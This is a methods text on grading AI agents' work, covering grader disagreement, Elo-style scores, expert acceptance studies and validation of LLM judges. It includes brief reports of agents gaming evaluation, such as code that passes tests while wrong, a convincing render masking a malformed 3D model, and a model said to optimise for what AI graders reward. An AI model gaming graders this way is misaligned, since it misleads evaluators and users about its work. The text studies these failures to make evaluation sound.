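When there isn't time to discuss every case, patterns in the grades can help explain why graders disagree. If one grader is involved in most disagreements, that person may need more training or a simpler task. If most disagreements involve one criterion, its wording is the likely cause. When graders mark the same items again weeks later, disagreements caused by different opinions will tend to recur, while those caused by careless mistakes will mostly disappear.

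Graders are more likely to make mistakes when they have to search a lot of material. RuVerBench's coding runs average about 49,000 tokens, or pieces of words, compared with 7,000 for its research reports. A hired team and an internal group graded everything separately, and each group's accuracy was measured against the final labels and averaged over passes and failures. The internal group scored 93.6% on research reports but 86.2% on coding runs. The hired team, whose members had to understand Python and Linux for the coding runs, scored about 95% on both.

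RuVerBench treated unclear criteria as faults in the rubric and removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of these required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date or source. Such a criterion can stay if the task specifies a date or source, for example "the prices on the operator's website on 1 May".

Training annotators is the wrong way to resolve differences of opinion. If a coordinator tells experts which kind of hotel to prefer, they will agree more, but their grades will reflect the coordinator's taste. This is acceptable if the benchmark openly adopts a standard, such as one travel company's guidelines, but misleading if the paper presents the grades as expert opinion.

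### Majority labels or the full spread

Benchmark builders handle the remaining disagreements between annotators in different ways. RuVerBench resolved each one and published a single label. Qu and colleagues took the majority choice of three experts and left out pairs of plans without a clear winner when they fitted TripScore's weights.

Combining several grades into a single label makes a pass rate easy to calculate and removes many mistakes. If three graders are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

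This benefit depends on there being a right answer. If 70% of experts prefer one plan and 30% prefer the other, the majority of three randomly chosen experts will favour the less popular plan about 22% of the time. The label then looks as certain as one on which everybody agrees.

The alternative is to keep every vote. A plan that wins two votes out of three could earn two-thirds of a win, and an agent's score would be its average share of votes. This preserves the difference between a narrow preference and a clear one. However, some disagreement comes from mistakes, and three votes are too few to show whether the dissenting expert had a different opinion or misread the plan.

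When a benchmark includes both factual criteria and preferences, it makes sense to resolve annotators' disagreements on the factual criteria and keep the spread of their grades on the preferences. Keeping the original grades for both lets other researchers calculate scores with and without resolving disagreements, and see whether the ranking of agents changes.

### The ceiling on a grader's score

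If experts disagree, no automatic grader can match all of them. Qu and colleagues try to allow for this when they interpret TripScore's 60.29% agreement with the experts' majority choices. They assume that every comparison has one right answer, which each expert gives with probability r. An expert who is wrong picks one of the other two answers at random. Two experts then agree with probability:

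r² + (1 − r)²/2

Setting the rate at which two experts agree to 0.7169 gives r = 0.839. Under these assumptions, a perfect grader would agree with any one expert 83.9% of the time, so the experts' agreement with each other is not the upper limit on a grader's agreement with an expert.

Let m be the probability that TripScore gives the right answer. Its agreement with one expert would be:

0.839m + (1 − m) × 0.161/2

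Setting this to 0.6029 gives m = 0.689. Dividing 0.689 by 0.839 gives 82%, which Qu and colleagues describe as TripScore's share of the human ceiling.

The calculation holds only if all experts are equally reliable, all comparisons are equally hard, and errors are independent. The 60.29% is agreement with majority choices, after removing cases where the majority rejected both plans or there was no majority. The calculation instead treats it as agreement with individual experts choosing among three answers.

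If each expert is right 83.9% of the time, about 98% of the remaining majority choices should be right. A perfect grader would therefore match about 98% of them, and TripScore's 60.29% would be about 61% of the attainable level, not 82%.

Qu and colleagues check their model by predicting how often all three experts agree. The prediction is close to the observed 59.0%, but a very different model fits equally well. In this alternative, all experts would agree on about 47% of comparisons and be divided on the rest, with 48% of experts choosing each plan and 4% rejecting both. It also predicts about 72% agreement between two experts and 59% among all three. If it is right, a perfect grader could match only about three-quarters of the majority choices, and TripScore would be at roughly 80% of the attainable level.

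So the 82% could be about right, but only if much of the disagreement is real difference of opinion, and the published formula assumes there is none. Collecting more votes on a sample of comparisons would help show how much there is. If 20 experts judged the same pair and split 10 to 10, independent mistakes would be unlikely to explain the split.

Reporting agreement as a percentage of a ceiling can also make a grader look better than it is, because guessing between two plans already gives 50%. TripScore is about 10 points above guessing, out of a possible 48 or so if experts' disagreements are mistakes, or about 25 if they are mostly differences of opinion. A paper that reports an adjusted figure should therefore give the raw agreement and the score for guessing next to it.

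### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Graders may also share an error that comes from their handbook. If the handbook includes TravelPlanner's rule against repeating a restaurant, graders will agree almost perfectly but all reject some good trips.

The bar experiment shows how common shared errors can be. In the hardest condition, the two longest bars differed by one pixel. Pairs of people agreed on 52% of items, but more than a third of those agreements were on the wrong bar (about 19% of all items).

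Settling disagreements can't remove errors that annotators share. RuVerBench's adjudicators rechecked the roughly 10% of labels on which the two groups differed, so any mistake that both groups made would still be in the final labels.

A builder can look for these mistakes by rechecking a random sample of the grades everyone agreed on, preferably with evidence that the graders didn't have. For a reproduction task, someone could run code that both graders passed after only reading it. For the retreat near Lyon, someone could phone the venue and ask whether a wheelchair fits through the bedroom doors. If 4 of 100 rechecked grades are wrong, the error rate among all such grades is probably between 1% and 10%.

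## Asking experts to compare or accept whole results

Graders can agree on every criterion and still pass a deliverable with a serious fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To catch such faults, a benchmark builder can ask an expert to judge the deliverable as a whole, without a list of criteria. In a comparison, the expert picks the better of two deliverables for the same task without knowing who made them. In an acceptance judgement, the expert says whether the person who requested the work would accept it. That person could be a client, an editor, or the maintainer who decides which changes go into a software project.

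An expert who compares two plans for the retreat near Lyon may clearly prefer one even if neither venue has wheelchair access and the group can't use either. Asking whether each plan is acceptable should expose that problem, but if the expert accepts both, the organiser still doesn't know which one to book.

### Running the judgements

A comparison can follow these steps:

1. Remove clues to the author from both deliverables, as in rubric grading.
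2. Show them in random order, so that a habit of favouring the first one doesn't help any particular agent.
3. Have the expert read the request and inspect each deliverable separately before comparing them.
4. Allow a tie, and offer "neither is usable" as a separate answer, as TripScore did.
5. Ask for a short reason that points to a page, figure or file.
6. Have at least two more experts judge the same pair independently.

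*WorkFactory* (2026) gives similar instructions in its prompt for an LLM judge. The prompt also instructs the judge not to use a deliverable's style to guess which system made it, a rule that people may find hard to follow.

An acceptance judgement needs a clear standard, because "Is this good enough?" lets each expert apply a personal one. A better question is "Would the organiser book this plan without redoing any of it?" For a reproduced paper, the question could be "Would you base your next experiment on this repository?", and the expert should be able to run the code before answering. It also helps to record the main reason for each rejection and the expert's estimate of the repair time, because a plan that needs five minutes of work is very different from one that the organiser has to start again.

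### Turning choices into scores

The simplest score is a win rate, the share of comparisons that an agent wins. The builder has to decide in advance whether a tie counts as a win, half a win or nothing.

When several agents meet each other, and some pairs meet more often than others, builders usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each agent one score, R, and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two scores:

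P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The number 400 comes from the Elo ratings used in chess, so many benchmarks report these as Elo scores. Two agents with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an agent with a 400-point lead is favored 10 to 1. A program computes the scores that make the observed results most likely.

Suppose three agents plan the same 20 trips and experts compare every pair of plans, with no ties.

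| Pair | Observed wins for the first agent | Wins the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 15 of 20 | 13.7 |
| B against C | 12 of 20 | 10.7 |
| A against C | 13 of 20 | 14.3 |

The fitted scores place A about 135 points above B, and B about 25 above C. The model reproduces each agent's total wins (28, 17 and 15) but not the results of individual pairings, because one score per agent can't represent C doing unusually well against A. The model would fail badly if A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A.

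Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 1,200 on one leaderboard isn't comparable with 1,200 on another. Scores for very weak agents are also imprecise. In *WorkFactory*, the 95% interval is 363 to 792 for the weakest of six models and 1,594 to 1,631 for the strongest. This is probably because a model that loses nearly every time gets much the same results whether it is somewhat worse than its opponents or far worse.

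### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. The OpenAI team chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files, and the professional's deliverable. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

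For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and models. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models the team tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting won 50% and tied 21%, so the gap between them depends on how ties are counted. It is 3 points if a tie counts as a success, 6.5 if it counts as half a success and 10 if it counts as a failure.

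Many later results on GDPval tasks come from model judges and aren't comparable with these. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare each deliverable with the expert's. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which a model judge compares AI systems only with each other.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so the automatic grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin. Chance agreement is much higher for weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time.

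A deliverable can lose to a professional's and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the work GPT-5 had lost with. These experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. In 23% of the ratings they preferred GPT-5's version, contrary to the original verdict, and in most of the rest they called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if its winning and tied work was usable, at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use. Treating the win rate as an acceptance rate would greatly underestimate how much of the model's work is usable.

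### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask experts whether agents' work is acceptable on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and web games. Most come from freelancers who sold the team examples of their past work, including the client's brief and the finished deliverable. On average, a project took 29 hours and cost $633.

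The team first tried a rubric for each project, but deliverables could meet its criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Evaluators now compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. They forgive small flaws that the freelancer's version also has. Each project passes or fails by majority vote of three evaluators, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

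In 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues also compared agents with each other, because acceptance rates near zero barely distinguish them. On a Bradley–Terry scale with the professionals fixed at 1,000, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. By the formula above, Manus should beat the professional about 5.6% of the time, more than twice its automation rate. The scores are therefore good for ranking agents but poor for predicting how often a client would accept their work.

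The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of acceptance judgements, but this is weak evidence that they can recognise good work, because two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. The team's own checks are more informative. The team audited every accepted deliverable, and two authors re-examined a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, which is higher than the best agent's score.

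Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 12% to 21%. Some of the gain comes from a better setup. Agents had up to one hour in the original tests and now have up to 24, and a second agent criticises their work before they submit it.

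The evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's and are trained to spot common faults in AI work. This helps them find real problems, but it may also make them stricter with agents than a client would be. Nobody knows how often they would reject a second freelancer's version of the same project, so the highest score an agent could realistically reach may be well below 100%.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

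In software, researchers can compare experts' acceptance with automatic grading. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge.

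Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. In one, the main function was wrong even though the tests passed. METR estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, while the original developers took 1.3 hours on an average task. So the agent's work had some value, although a maintainer couldn't use it as it was. But four cases are very few, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

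METR (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

METR treats this 68% as the best achievable result and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. They rejected some changes over style or project standards, but others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem.

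The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it is imprecise. With 47 changes, the true rate for human work could be between about 54% and 80%, so a model's adjusted 50% could be between 43% and 63%. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points. It therefore seems safe to conclude that tests overstate acceptance, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would.

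Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, which no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems.

### FrontierCode: writing the maintainer's standards down

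For FrontierCode, Cognition had more than 20 maintainers define in advance what "mergeable" means in their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Tests, rubrics and other verifiers then apply those standards to each submission, so maintainers don't have to review every new model's code, which would be slow and expensive. In version 1.1, a submission that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero, and the score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

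Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, which also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists version 2.0 in the firm's main index and version 1.1 as a legacy test. If version 2.0 averages rubric scores as 1.1 did, submissions without a blocker can still earn partial scores, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge half of a model's changes. The separate pass rate that Cognition reported for 1.1 is closer to measuring that share.

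FrontierCode is therefore a rubric benchmark built around an acceptance question. It can grade a new model without asking the maintainers again, but it can miss faults they didn't anticipate. Having them review a sample of the submissions blind, as METR did, would show how often this happens.

### Where overall judgements mislead

The great advantage of an overall judgement is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong. METR's reviewers could reject a change for missing documentation even though no test checked for it. The drawback is that an expert has to look at every new deliverable. Comparing every pair of 10 agents on 30 tasks takes 1,350 comparisons, even if only one expert judges each. Comparing each agent with one fixed opponent takes 300. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need every pair to be compared on every task, so a benchmark can use a number of comparisons between these two.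 Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects.

Developers also can't learn what to fix from a verdict alone, so it helps to have experts write down their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues found from the experts' explanations that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. But experts tend to write down the first decisive fault they notice, so counts of reasons will leave out other faults in the same deliverable.

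Experts may also be swayed by polish. For one freelance project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it submitted with a crude and malformed 3D model. An evaluator could discover the model's flaws only by opening the file. Similarly, a tidy repository with an excellent README might beat one that really reproduces the paper. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how GDPval's experts are encouraged to think like customers instead of judging surface features. Presentation clearly affects the scores, since instructing GPT-5 to check its files, mostly for layout errors, raised its win rate by 5 points. Some of that gain is deserved, because more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, which would bother a client.

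Removing names doesn't fully hide where a deliverable came from. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who dislikes AI writing could mark it down without meaning to. Asking experts at the end to guess who made each deliverable would show how well the blinding worked. If the experts guess correctly most of the time, the builder can check whether their preferences differ when they guess wrong.

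A win rate depends on the opponent. An agent that beats one accountant's spreadsheet 74% of the time might win less often against a better accountant's. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with stronger opponents as models improve, which would keep the benchmark difficult. Some agents would have to be tested against both the old and new opponents to keep all the scores on one scale.

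### Combining them with a rubric

A rubric is the better choice when the requirements are clear, when many agents need grading, or when developers want to know which step fails. Rubrics usually suit paper reproduction, because an expert can't tell from a quick look whether 40 experiments ran correctly. Comparison suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as the pace of a holiday, and it can rank agents even when all of their work is usable or none of it is. To claim that someone could use the work as delivered, the benchmark builder needs experts to judge whether they would accept it, at least on a sample.

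Most builders can combine the methods. Suppose a rubric passes 100 of 180 travel plans, or 56%. The builder picks 60 plans at random, and experts who haven't seen the rubric or the scores decide whether an organiser would book each one.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric passes | 25 | 10 |
| Rubric fails | 3 | 22 |

The 13 disagreements show where the rubric may need work. The sample also gives a better estimate of how many plans are acceptable. Experts accepted 71% of the sampled plans that passed the rubric and 12% of those that failed, so about 81 of the 180 plans, or 45%, are probably acceptable.

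This correction may not carry over to new agents. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match people's overall acceptance rate on four older agents. The judge then accepted work from two newer models at more than twice the rate that people did. A builder who adds a stronger agent should therefore have experts judge a fresh sample of its work.

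## Using a language model as the grader and checking it against people

Experts can't judge every new deliverable, so most benchmarks for open-ended work use a language model for some of the grading. The builder then has to find out how often the model's verdicts match those of careful human graders, and how much its mistakes change the published scores.

### How SimpleJudge grades a repository

An attempt to reproduce a paper can contain more text than a model can read at once. SimpleJudge, the LLM judge that Starace and colleagues built for PaperBench, therefore grades each leaf of the rubric separately:

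1. A program selects the kinds of file that could matter. For a criterion about code, these are source files, documentation and settings. For one about results, they are documentation and any tables or similar text files that changed during the rerun.
2. If the files fit into the judge's context window (the text a model can take in at once), the judge gets all of them. Otherwise it sees only their names, ranks them by relevance to the criterion and gets the top ten, or fewer if ten don't fit.
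3. The judge also gets the paper, the author's clarifications and the preceding criteria. It describes what a correct solution would look like, then gives a pass or fail with reasons.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, converts the answer to a 1 or a 0, and a program combines these verdicts up the tree.

The judge rereads the paper for every criterion, so grading one attempt takes about 50 million tokens of input, or roughly 120,000 per criterion. Choosing files by name can also lead the judge to fail a correct implementation it hasn't seen, for example if the key function is in a file called utils.py that doesn't make the top ten.

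To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval from attempts at five papers, four of them from PaperBench. They started some attempts from scratch and made others by modifying the authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the team compared several models' verdicts with theirs using F1:

precision = share of the judge's passes that people also passed

recall = share of people's passes that the judge also passed

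F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge model | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini as the grader because it did almost as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. A human expert would cost about $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

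o3-mini's F1 varied widely by type of leaf, from 0.94 on results to 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. The agents of 2025 earned nearly all their credit from code leaves, so the judge was least accurate on the leaves that determined most of their scores. JudgeEval also contains no attempts designed to fool the judge.

### Newer judges, compared with human annotators

F1 can be misleading when most criteria pass, because it doesn't count the failures a judge correctly identifies. In the coding part of RuVerBench, where 83% of the criteria pass, a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

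RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026), scores judges by balanced accuracy. This metric averages the share of true passes that the judge passes and the share of true fails that it fails. A judge that passes everything scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

To get accurate gold labels, the researchers gave a pilot test to four professional annotation teams for research reports and five for coding runs, then hired the most accurate team for each. Both scored above 90%. The researchers discussed the pilot errors with them and then clarified the guidelines. The hired teams and an internal group spent about 500 hours in total on labelling, or 12 minutes per criterion.

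The researchers had already removed ambiguous criteria, so a judge will probably do worse on a rubric that still contains some.

The table shows balanced accuracy for five of the 18 models and for the annotators, as percentages.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
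| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each column was about as accurate as the annotators. The comparison even favours the annotators, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the gold label and couldn't count as an error. But the best judge of research reports wasn't the best judge of coding runs, so a builder should choose a judge by testing candidates on the kind of work the benchmark covers.

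The judges mainly erred by passing work that met only part of a criterion or failing work for lacking something the criterion didn't require. In one example, a criterion said the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to disclose a password-like key, but quoted one of those instructions as its reason. The judge passed it for keeping the key secret, even though quoting the instruction violated the criterion.

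Judges also differed in how strict they were on each kind of work. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs but lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. The errors of the three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research and 21% on coding, so a majority vote among different models could correct many mistakes that only one of them makes. TraceDance also uses three judges but averages their scores.

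### Wording, batches and repeated votes

RuVerBench tested common ways of running a judge, using six models and a fifth of the data. In one test, the judges were told to pass a criterion only if the work satisfied it explicitly and completely. On coding runs, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

The results suggest that a prompt that improves one judge may make another worse. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but this is doubtful because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding runs and its results still changed a lot. The sample also probably contained only about 30 failed coding criteria, so a few different verdicts could move a score by several points.

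Asking about several criteria in one call is cheaper because the judge reads the deliverable only once. Grouping criteria made little consistent difference to accuracy on research reports. On coding runs, every model was less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. The coding runs were about seven times as long, and the evidence for each criterion could be scattered across many steps.

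Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, especially on coding runs. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, so one vote from each of three models may be better than three votes from one model.

### A simple prompt is often enough

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, by Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026), compares five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded work: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA.

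The simplest method puts the experts' rubric and the work being graded into one prompt. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The third uses a separate call for each checklist item. In the fourth, a model turns the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria, and in the fifth, a program searches for a better prompt. The last two tune the judge on examples written by models.

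The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grades, as a percentage of the grading scale. Lower is better, and a dash means the researchers didn't use the method on that set.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| One call per item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
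| Tree of criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt search | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single prompt was best or nearly best on every set. It also did slightly better on the essays than three office assistants without writing expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

Some of the other methods may have failed because of technical faults. On the DNA logs, four models had exactly the same error, 18.8%, after prompt search, which is unlikely unless the new prompts led them all to give nearly the same grades. The results support starting with the experts' own rubric, but they don't show that the other methods can't work.

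Grading each criterion in a separate call helped weaker models. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. This fits RuVerBench's finding that judges do better on long work with one criterion per call, but the single prompt did better on the DNA logs, even though some ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Dev and colleagues tested only older models and no reasoning models, so a builder should try both methods with a current judge.

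### When the question is a matter of expert taste

Most criteria in these tests have an answer that a careful reader can find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, which is a harder judgment.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

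The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance. The human figure is also rough. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging research proposals, even though both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Being better at agent tasks apparently doesn't make a model better at this kind of judging.

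Part of the difficulty came from the proposals the models saw, each of which answered a question such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for. The rubric told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

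When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Eighteen pairs are too few to measure the gain precisely, but hiding information that a judge overuses is easy to try.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences in the study agreed only 53% of the time. A benchmark builder can't validate a judge against labels that inconsistent, because even a judge's perfect match with one expert would be little evidence that it would match another. The discussions and the filtering produced labels consistent enough to use, but the results apply only to the clearer choices.

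Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have built a larger collection of 1,099 real research proposals. Experts have judged 327 of them, which would make the margin of error about half of TASTE's.

### Validating a judge before using its scores

A judge that did well on someone else's benchmark may still do badly on a new one. A builder can test it in six steps:

1. Collect deliverables that nobody used while writing the judge's prompt. Include weak and strong systems, and models from several companies.
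2. Have two people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settle their disagreements.
3. For each type of criterion, count how many true passes and true fails the judge recognises.
4. Compare the judge's pass rate with the human pass rate for each agent.
5. Run the judge on the same work several times and count the verdicts that change. If it compares two deliverables, also swap their order.
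6. Repeat the test whenever the judge model, its prompt or the number of criteria per call changes.

The sample has to be fairly large. If the judge correctly marks 80 of 100 true fails, the 95% interval for that rate is about 8 points either way. Those fails should come from many deliverables, because an error about one repository may lead the judge to misgrade dozens of that repository's criteria.

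A judge may favour work from its own model family. A higher score for that family isn't evidence of favouritism, because the work may be better. Human grades help separate the two explanations. The invented example below uses a judge from company A.

| Whose work | People pass | Judge passes | Judge's leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's agent | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Other companies' agents | 44% | 47% | 3 points |

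Suppose Company A's agent deserves to score 8 points higher than the others, but a judge model from the same company scores it 13 points higher. The extra 5 points could come from favouritism, or from leniency towards some other feature of the work, such as length. To distinguish these, the builder can have another company's model grade the same deliverables. If the extra 5 points disappear, favouritism becomes more likely.

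The order of the options can also affect a model's judgment. In TASTE, swapping two proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes a consistent preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't make an unstable judge accurate. The models whose answers changed most with the order also tended to score worst.

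Total scores can make a judge look more consistent than it is. When RuVerBench repeated the coding test, the judges' overall scores typically varied by about 1 point or less. Individual verdicts could have changed much more often, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. This matters when one criterion is a gate, because a single changed verdict can then turn a score of 90% into zero.

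Judges also need testing on each new generation of agents, as the Center for AI Safety's overly lenient judge showed. Agents may also learn what earns high scores from judges. Mowshowitz's impression in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Even an unmeasured impression like this is a good reason to have people grade some of a new agent's work before publishing its score.

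### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If the builder knows how often a judge errs in each direction, a formula can correct the pass rate. Let p be the true pass rate, s the share of true passes that the judge recognises, and c the share of true fails that it recognises. The judge's passes consist of recognised passes and missed fails:

observed pass rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

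p = (observed pass rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good deliverables and fails 80% of bad ones, and it passes 50% of an agent's deliverables overall. The share that are actually good is then (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Out of 100 deliverables, the judge passes about 39 of the 43 good ones and 11 of the 57 bad ones, for a total of 50.

The builder needs both rates, not just their average. This judge has a balanced accuracy of 85%, but so does one that recognises 80% of true passes and 90% of true fails. With the second judge, an observed pass rate of 50% would imply a true pass rate of 57% instead of 43%. Papers that test judges should therefore publish both rates.

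If the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, correcting for them doesn't change the ranking, but it widens the gaps between scores. With this judge, an observed difference of 7 points means a true difference of 10.

The formula gives bad answers in several situations.

- **The agent's work is different from the test sample.** Suppose the judge recognises only 60% of fails in a new agent's polished work. An observed 50% then implies a true rate of 20%, not 43%.
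- **The judge is barely better than guessing.** The denominator, s + c − 1, is then close to zero. At 0.2, an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected one.
- **The error rates come from a small sample.** If the builder measured them on 100 true passes and 100 true fails, the 95% interval for the 43% is about 36% to 50%, however much work the judge has graded. The formula can even give a negative pass rate, for example when this judge passes only 15% of the work.
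- **The score mixes different kinds of criteria.** SimpleJudge was much better on results than on code, so one pair of error rates wouldn't suit a whole PaperBench rubric. The builder would have to correct each type separately before applying the weights.
- **The human grades are wrong.** The formula corrects the judge towards the gold labels, including any mistakes in them.

Even when the formula works, it corrects only the average. It can't identify which of the 50 passes were undeserved, so it doesn't help a customer decide whether to use a particular plan.

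### Adding a small human sample to many judge grades

A safer method is to have people grade a random sample of the work that the builder wants to score. The judge grades everything, and the sample shows how far its average is off:

estimate = judge's average on all the work + (human average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 travel plans and the judge passes 500. People grade 100 of them, chosen at random.

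| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 41 | 11 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 44 |

In this sample, people pass 45 plans and the judge passes 52, so the judge is 7 points too lenient. The estimate is 50% − 7%, or 43%, with a standard error of about 4.1 points, compared with 5.0 for the human sample alone. To get the same precision without the judge, people would have to grade about 150 plans instead of 100.

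This method doesn't need error rates from an older test. It also works for average rubric scores, since the builder can subtract any two averages. But the sample has to be random, because if people grade only the plans that look suspicious, the difference between the judge's grades and theirs will be too large.

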